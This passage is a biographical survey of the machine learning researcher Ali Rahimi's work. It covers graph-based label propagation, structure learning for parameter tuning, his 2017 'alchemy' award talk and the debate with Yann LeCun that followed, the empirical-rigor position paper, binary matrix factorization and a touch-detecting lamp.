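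The first step builds a graph that links similar data points and spreads the known labels across it. Each unlabelled point gets its label from where a random walk starting there would end. The walk follows links, favouring strong ones, until it reaches a labelled point. If it would end at a positive example 80% of the time and a negative one 20% of the time, the point gets a positive label with confidence 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The walk can also stop at any step, so confidence falls with distance from the labelled examples. The method calculates these probabilities by solving a system of linear equations, without simulating any walks. The second step trains a support vector machine on the inferred labels, leaving out points whose confidence is too low.

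The main competitor, manifold regularization, does both jobs at once by training a support vector machine with an extra penalty when neighbouring points get different predictions. Kveton and colleagues show how this can fail on a small problem with two labelled points. In their example, the extra penalty for a straight-line boundary is a multiple of one the support vector machine already has. Increasing it makes the predictions less confident but doesn't move the boundary, so the unlabelled points have no effect on the classification. Rahimi had made a similar point in his thesis, where unlabelled video frames were useless without an assumption about motion.

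In most of their tests on three standard datasets, the two-step method did better than manifold regularization. The method's weakness is that the second step treats the inferred labels as correct, so mistakes in the first step carry over. Kveton and colleagues bound the final error in terms of how well the inferred labels fit the known ones. They found the bound impractical for choosing how often the walk should stop, so they recommend choosing it by testing on held-out data.

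Yang and Rahimi, in *Structure Learning for Optimization* (2011), took splitting further with a program that learns how to divide a problem. They wanted to tune the settings of other programs, such as a face detector, where the only way to judge a combination of settings is to run the program, which can take minutes. They call two settings decoupled if the best value of one does not depend on the value of the other. In a video streaming program, for example, one could probably tune most of the audio settings separately from the video settings.

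To test a pair of settings, their algorithm gives all the other settings random values, then changes one of the pair and checks whether the best value of the other shifts. If it does, the algorithm links the two in a graph, which can greatly shorten the search. With 50 settings and ten possible values for each, a full search has 10⁵⁰ combinations. If each setting affects only its neighbours in a chain, searching along the chain takes about 4,900 evaluations, and if none affect each other, 500 are enough.

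Yang and Rahimi tried the method on nine artificial functions of 50 variables, with 10,000 evaluations each. It beat three established optimisers on six of them, sometimes by a wide margin, and tied with the best one on a seventh. On three functions it found the exact minimum of 0, presumably because its grid happened to include that point, which inflates those scores. On Powell's function it reached 19.4, while one competitor got down to 0.014.

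The gains on real programs depended on how independent the settings were. For the face detector, the algorithm needed 90 evaluations to find that two of the five settings could be tuned separately, and the error rate ended up to 7% better than the competitors'. A scene recogniser, whose settings were tightly linked, improved by only about two percentage points. For a document classifier with 101 settings, the algorithm found no links, and Yang and Rahimi later came across a 2007 proof that this was correct. Tuning each setting separately gave the classifier a score of 0.676, compared with 0.632 for the best competitor. They tuned on the test documents, so these scores measure how well the search worked, not how well the classifier would do on new documents.

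This method uses randomness only to set the background values for each test. Unlike random features, which save time by not looking for structure in the data, it takes time to find structure so that it can solve small problems by plain grid search.

### After Intel

The 2011 paper lists Rahimi at Red Bow Labs in Berkeley, with an email address there, so he had apparently left Intel by then. ML Anthology lists nothing more by him until 2019, although he was at Google by 2017. The available sources do not cover the years between 2011 and 2017, including what Red Bow Labs did and how long he stayed there.

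## Google, the 2017 award talk and what followed

Rahimi was at Google by February 2017, when a footnote in *Electron-Proton Dynamics in Deep Learning* (2017) placed him at Google Research. In the *Science* article *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson (2018) described him as an artificial intelligence researcher at Google in San Francisco. Neither source gives a job title or the date he joined.

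### Theory work before the talk

The February 2017 paper is about when gradient descent finds the right weights for a neural network. Rahimi, Sachdeva, Zhang and Rina Panigrahy of Google published a later version in 2018, *Convergence Results for Neural Networks via Electrodynamics*. A two-layer network with fixed weights labels the data, and a second network of the same size is trained on those labels. Gradient descent has to find the first layer's weights, whereas the random features method leaves them at their random starting values.

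Each hidden unit computes σ(x, w), where x is the input and w the unit's weights. Averaged over inputs, the squared error depends on the hidden weights only through Φ(θ, w) = E[σ(X, θ)σ(X, w)], which is a kernel. If the output weights aᵢ stay fixed and Φ(θ, θ) is constant, the part of the error that training can change is

2 Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢaⱼ Φ(θᵢ, θⱼ) + 2 Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ Φ(θᵢ, wⱼ)

This has the same form as the energy of a set of electric charges. The target weights wⱼ are fixed protons with charges bⱼ, and the trained weights θᵢ are electrons. The electrons repel each other and move towards the protons. Training succeeds if every electron ends up on a proton.

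With the ordinary electrical force, a classical result called Earnshaw's theorem shows that an electron has no stable resting place away from the protons. The curvatures of the energy around a charge in empty space add up to zero, so if the energy rises in one direction it must fall in another. But the electrical potential is infinite at zero distance, and no bounded σ can produce that, so the full results need other potentials and more assumptions, such as normally distributed inputs. In the experiments, gradient descent learned two-layer networks with common choices of σ but apparently not deeper ones. The paper describes the gap between its theory and practice as large.

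### The award talk

NeurIPS gave its 2017 Test of Time award to the first random features paper. Rahimi and Recht wrote the acceptance speech, Rahimi delivered it, and Recht posted the text on his blog.

After a short history of the paper, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He did not mean that it failed to work, since alchemists had developed metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and chemists later had to abandon most of their theories. He thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but researchers were now building systems for health care and public debate. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he also mentioned elections when he spoke. He wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

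Rahimi's main example was a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions. It computes W₁W₂x and is trained to reproduce Ax, for a known matrix A, by minimising the average of ‖W₁W₂x − Ax‖². A is badly conditioned, meaning it stretches inputs far more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent made fast progress at first and then almost none, although it had not reached a local minimum.

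A version with one number per layer, a and b, shows why. The loss is ½(ab − s)², where s is how much A stretches one direction. When a and b are equal and nearly right, a gradient step of size η removes a fraction 2ηs of the remaining error. With η = 0.1 and s = 1, the error halves about every three steps. With s = 0.00001, halving it takes about 350,000 steps. A much larger η would speed up the weak direction, but gradient descent uses the same η for both, and with η above 1 the strong direction would not converge.

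Rahimi compared this with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which treats the network as roughly linear around its current weights and solves a least squares problem at each step. This corrects for the different curvatures, and the algorithm did not stall. The example shows that training can be slow even without a local minimum or noisy data. It is much weaker evidence about why large networks train slowly, because Rahimi and Recht chose A to be difficult.

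Rahimi and Ben Recht had used a matrix with a condition number of 10²⁰, which a colleague thought was high. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the weakest directions of such a matrix would normally be lost to rounding error. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted after the conference, reported similar behaviour at 10⁵ and linked to code so that readers could try it.

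A more damaging correction concerned an email Rahimi had read out from an engineer called Boris. The error of Boris's model had gone from under 25% to almost 100% after another team changed how the TensorFlow software rounded numbers, which Rahimi presented as evidence that gradient descent is fragile. In fact, the new rounding had turned a setting of the Adam optimiser from 0.999 into 1. Adam scales its steps using a running average of squared gradients, in which each new value gets a weight of 1 minus that setting. A setting of 1 gives new values no weight, and a correction term then divides by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug, but stood by two other reports from TensorFlow's issues page, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

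Rahimi also questioned batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread over each batch of training examples. Its inventors said that it speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. Rahimi asked what evidence there was for that, and why reducing the shift should help. The written speech also said that the method works amazingly well, but he left that sentence out on stage. He and Recht blamed the omission on panic.

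His question turned out to be a good one. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added shifting noise after the normalization layers and found that networks still trained quickly. They concluded that the method helps mainly by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

Rahimi asked the audience to run fewer experiments to beat benchmarks and more to explain something puzzling. He also wanted better tools for solving large linear systems and factorising matrices, so that researchers could try models that gradient descent handles badly. The addendum says that existing models are a poor test of new optimisers. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so a faster optimiser may do worse on that network simply because nobody designed the network for it.

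The addendum prioritizes better experiments over more mathematics and says that nobody is asking the field to slow down. It also calls work on ethics, fairness, interpretability and safety equally important. Rahimi's documented remarks on safety go little further. He was concerned with whether engineers understand the systems they deploy, and he did not discuss AI systems with harmful goals of their own.

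### The exchange with Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the alchemy comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He noted that engineers had telescopes before a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. In his view, theorists choose simple problems until a complicated one becomes useful enough to attract them, so practice usually comes before theory.

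LeCun also thought the talk was dangerous. He said the same attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because their losses are non-convex and nobody could guarantee that training would converge. Researchers turned instead to convex methods they could prove things about, including what he called "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award. He told Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning if he was unhappy with it.

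Rahimi had already done some of this work in the electrodynamics paper. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said that Moritz Hardt, another machine learning researcher, had given him the same advice a year earlier, but that a small group could make little progress. He agreed that alchemical methods were important and praised people with the intuition to make them work, including LeCun and many of Rahimi's colleagues at Google. He thought the problem was pedagogy, because researchers talk about entire models and newcomers have no small parts to learn from. He used "rigor" to mean "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let experts pass on what they know.

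LeCun liked the idea of simple theorems but doubted there would be many about neural networks. He pointed out that the three-body problem has no simple general solution either. Synced also quoted Yiran Chen of Duke University, who thought LeCun had overreacted and that the two positions were compatible.

LeCun and Rahimi mostly agreed, at least once Rahimi had explained himself. LeCun was defending the use of methods that nobody understands, and Rahimi had no objection to using them. But LeCun had some basis for his reading of the talk. Rahimi had spoken fondly of the "rigor police" at earlier conferences, naming theorists whose criticism he used to fear, and this does sound like nostalgia for the years when neural networks were out of favour. He meant the phrase to describe an inner voice that asks whether an explanation is good enough, but the addendum concedes that it backfired.

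LeCun had compared the preference for provable methods to looking for lost keys under a street light. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took up the image in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed that a demand for theory should not hold back useful algorithms, and cited a similar warning from Jack Edmonds, one of the first people to define efficient computation. But he argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than just find keys, can sensibly start where the light is good and work outwards. His argument supports using examples like the two-layer linear network, which nobody would use in practice.

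*Science* returned to the subject in spring 2018. Rahimi was worried about how researchers choose and build their methods, and Hutson distinguished this from two complaints that people often confuse it with: that researchers cannot reproduce each other's results, and that nobody can explain why a model reached a particular decision. "Many of us feel like we're operating on alien technology," Rahimi told the magazine, as Quartz's *Google’s engineers say that “magic spells” are ruining AI research* reported. François Chollet, also at Google, complained of "folklore and magic spells" in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018).

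People still make the comparison. Farrell (2026) illustrates a book review, *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, with a print of an alchemist's cluttered workshop. The caption jokes that this is how backpropagation works and links to the addendum.

### Optics as a model for deep learning

In an essay from early 2018, Rahimi described what he thought the field should aim for. A product manager had written to him about engineers who were scared to change a neural network. He could not think of a constructive reply and was tempted to say that perhaps they should be scared.

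Rahimi had taken up optics a few years earlier. Designing a lens is a lot like designing a deep network. The designer starts from a standard arrangement, simulates it, adds elements to correct its faults, and has a numerical optimiser tune the shapes and positions. But each of the 36 elements in the camera lens he showed corrected a particular distortion, and designers can say what each one does to the light.

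Optics can be taught this way because its theories form layers. Ray optics simplifies wave optics, which approximates Maxwell's equations, which follow from quantum physics. A designer can usually use the simpler theories and go down a level when they fail. Rahimi admits that these layers took about 300 years to develop. Galileo built a telescope with tenfold magnification long before Newton's ray optics, which was LeCun's point. But Galileo did not understand light well enough to correct the telescope's colour fringes or widen its view. Even early theories with silly assumptions were useful because people could calculate predictions from them.

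Rahimi then listed six phenomena that a theory of deep learning ought to explain. Several were in dispute, including the claim that networks do better on new data when training ends in a wide, shallow minimum rather than a sharp one. Rahimi thought this was logically impossible. He may have had in mind that sharpness depends on how the network is parameterized. With the loss (ab − 1)², the settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function, but the curvature in b is 2 at the first and 200 at the second.

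He was more confident that deep networks can memorise random labels and still do well on ordinary data, a result from a paper Recht co-wrote. When he tried to match the six phenomena with published explanations, he could not arrange the explanations into layers, and he suspected that some were false. He and a few colleagues had begun to collect researchers' informal explanations and test them by experiment. No published catalogue from that project is known.

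A commenter in the online discussion *I wanted to reply that maybe her engineers should be scared* (2018) objected that a lens element does a simple, local job, while a hidden unit is more like a small patch of a hologram. Training sets all the weights together, so a single unit may have no purpose that makes sense by itself. This is a serious problem for the analogy, but it would not rule out a quantitative theory of the whole network, which some researchers now say is emerging. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon uses that name for a mathematical science of how neural networks learn.

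### Empirical rigor

The experiments Rahimi wanted would also require researchers to change how they compare methods. He addressed this in *Winner's Curse?*, a short position paper he wrote with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko for a 2018 conference workshop. They argued that experimental standards had not kept up with the pace of new results, and that this had slowed progress in places.

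Their evidence came from other groups that had re-examined published work. One group properly tuned the settings of the LSTM, a standard language model from the 1990s, and found that it beat several newer designs. Another compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and found that most variants reached similar scores given enough tuning. In both cases, researchers had credited a new design with gains that came from tuning.

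The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, and the score of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If researchers run the old method once and report the best of 20 runs of the new one, the new one will look about 0.9 points better on average.

Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko suggested that papers should:

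- tune the important settings of every method, including the older ones used for comparison, and publish how they did it
- break results down by type of example, since an overall average can hide failures
- remove or change each new component separately to see which ones matter
- check that the results make sense, for instance by testing how a model responds to altered inputs
- report at least one case where the new method does not win.

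These steps take time and computing power and often make a result look less impressive, so the paper also criticises incentives that reward winning a comparison over learning from it. The paper's examples are persuasive, but they were selected to make a point and do not show how common the problem is. Later researchers took up the call for fuller reporting. Conferences have been slower to correct mistakes after publication, and *Position* (2025) argues that they still need an official track for refutations and critiques.

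### Binary matrix factorization

Rahimi's 2019 paper, *Faster Algorithms for Binary Matrix Factorization* (Kumar, Panigrahy and colleagues, 2019), is pure algorithm theory. It starts from a table A of zeros and ones, such as which customers bought which products. The task is to explain the table using k groups. One binary matrix, U, records which customers belong to each group, and another, V, records which products each group buys. The matrix product UV should match A as closely as possible, with error measured as the sum of squared differences. If a customer belongs to two groups that both buy a product, UV has a 2 where A can have at most a 1, so overlaps count as errors.

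Finding the best U and V is very hard. The new algorithm finds a pair whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible, in time 2^O(k² log k) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the table. In earlier methods, the factor 2^O(k² log k) was instead min(2^(2^k), 2ⁿ), where n is the number of columns. With ten groups (k = 10) and a very wide table, 2^(2^k) is 2¹⁰²⁴, while k² log₂ k gives about 2³³². Both numbers are too large to be practical, and the comparison ignores constants, but the new bound grows far more slowly.

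Kumar and colleagues also treat the table as a network of links between customers and products. A version of their method that counts absolute rather than squared errors approximates this network by separate blocks, with every customer in a block linked to every product in it. They knew of no earlier algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee for this problem. A third algorithm uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Its running time is 2^O(k³) times a polynomial, and it may use more than k groups, up to a constant multiple of k log m for a table with m rows.

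The constant in the main guarantee was large, at least 576 according to *Fast (1+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Binary Matrix Factorization* (Velingker, Vötsch and colleagues, 2023). If the best factorisation has an error of 10, that guarantee allows an error of at least 5,760. The 2023 paper's algorithms reduce the factor to 1 + ε for any chosen ε, so with ε = 0.1 the limit would be 11. Rahimi had asked in his talk for practical tools for factorising matrices, but the 2019 result is a theoretical advance and probably too slow for practical use.

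### The touch-sensitive lamp

*Learning to Detect Touches on Cluttered Tables* (Prabhakara, Amit and colleagues, 2023) lists an Ali Rahimi of Google Research among about 30 authors. The paper has no biographies, but this is probably the same person, since the employer and subject match. He had written about designing optical systems and had worked on camera tracking at MIT. Most of the authors are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate what he contributed.

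The device is a desk lamp that projects a screen onto the table and detects when someone touches it. Two infrared cameras sit 5 cm apart in the lamp's head, 48 cm above the table. The software shifts the right-hand image so that anything lying flat on the table lines up with the left-hand one. A finger touching the table then appears in nearly the same place in both images, and the offset grows as the finger rises. Based on the geometry, the offset measured on the table is only about half a millimetre for a fingertip 5 mm up, but more than 3 mm for one 3 cm up.

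Earlier systems usually found the fingertip and then applied a fixed rule about height, which works badly because fingers differ in thickness and approach at different angles. Prabhakara and colleagues trained a neural network to find fingertips and detect contact in one step. Labelling touches by eye would have been slow and unreliable, so they asked 13 volunteers to make set gestures with particular fingers on or above a cluttered table. This produced 50,000 labelled image pairs. The detector runs at 30 frames per second on a phone-class processor inside the lamp.

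No later publication, post or public statement can be tied to Rahimi with confidence, and it is unclear whether he still works at Google. One online bibliography lists papers under his name up to 2025, but it also credits him with work on timber contracts and power grids, so it evidently combines the work of several people.
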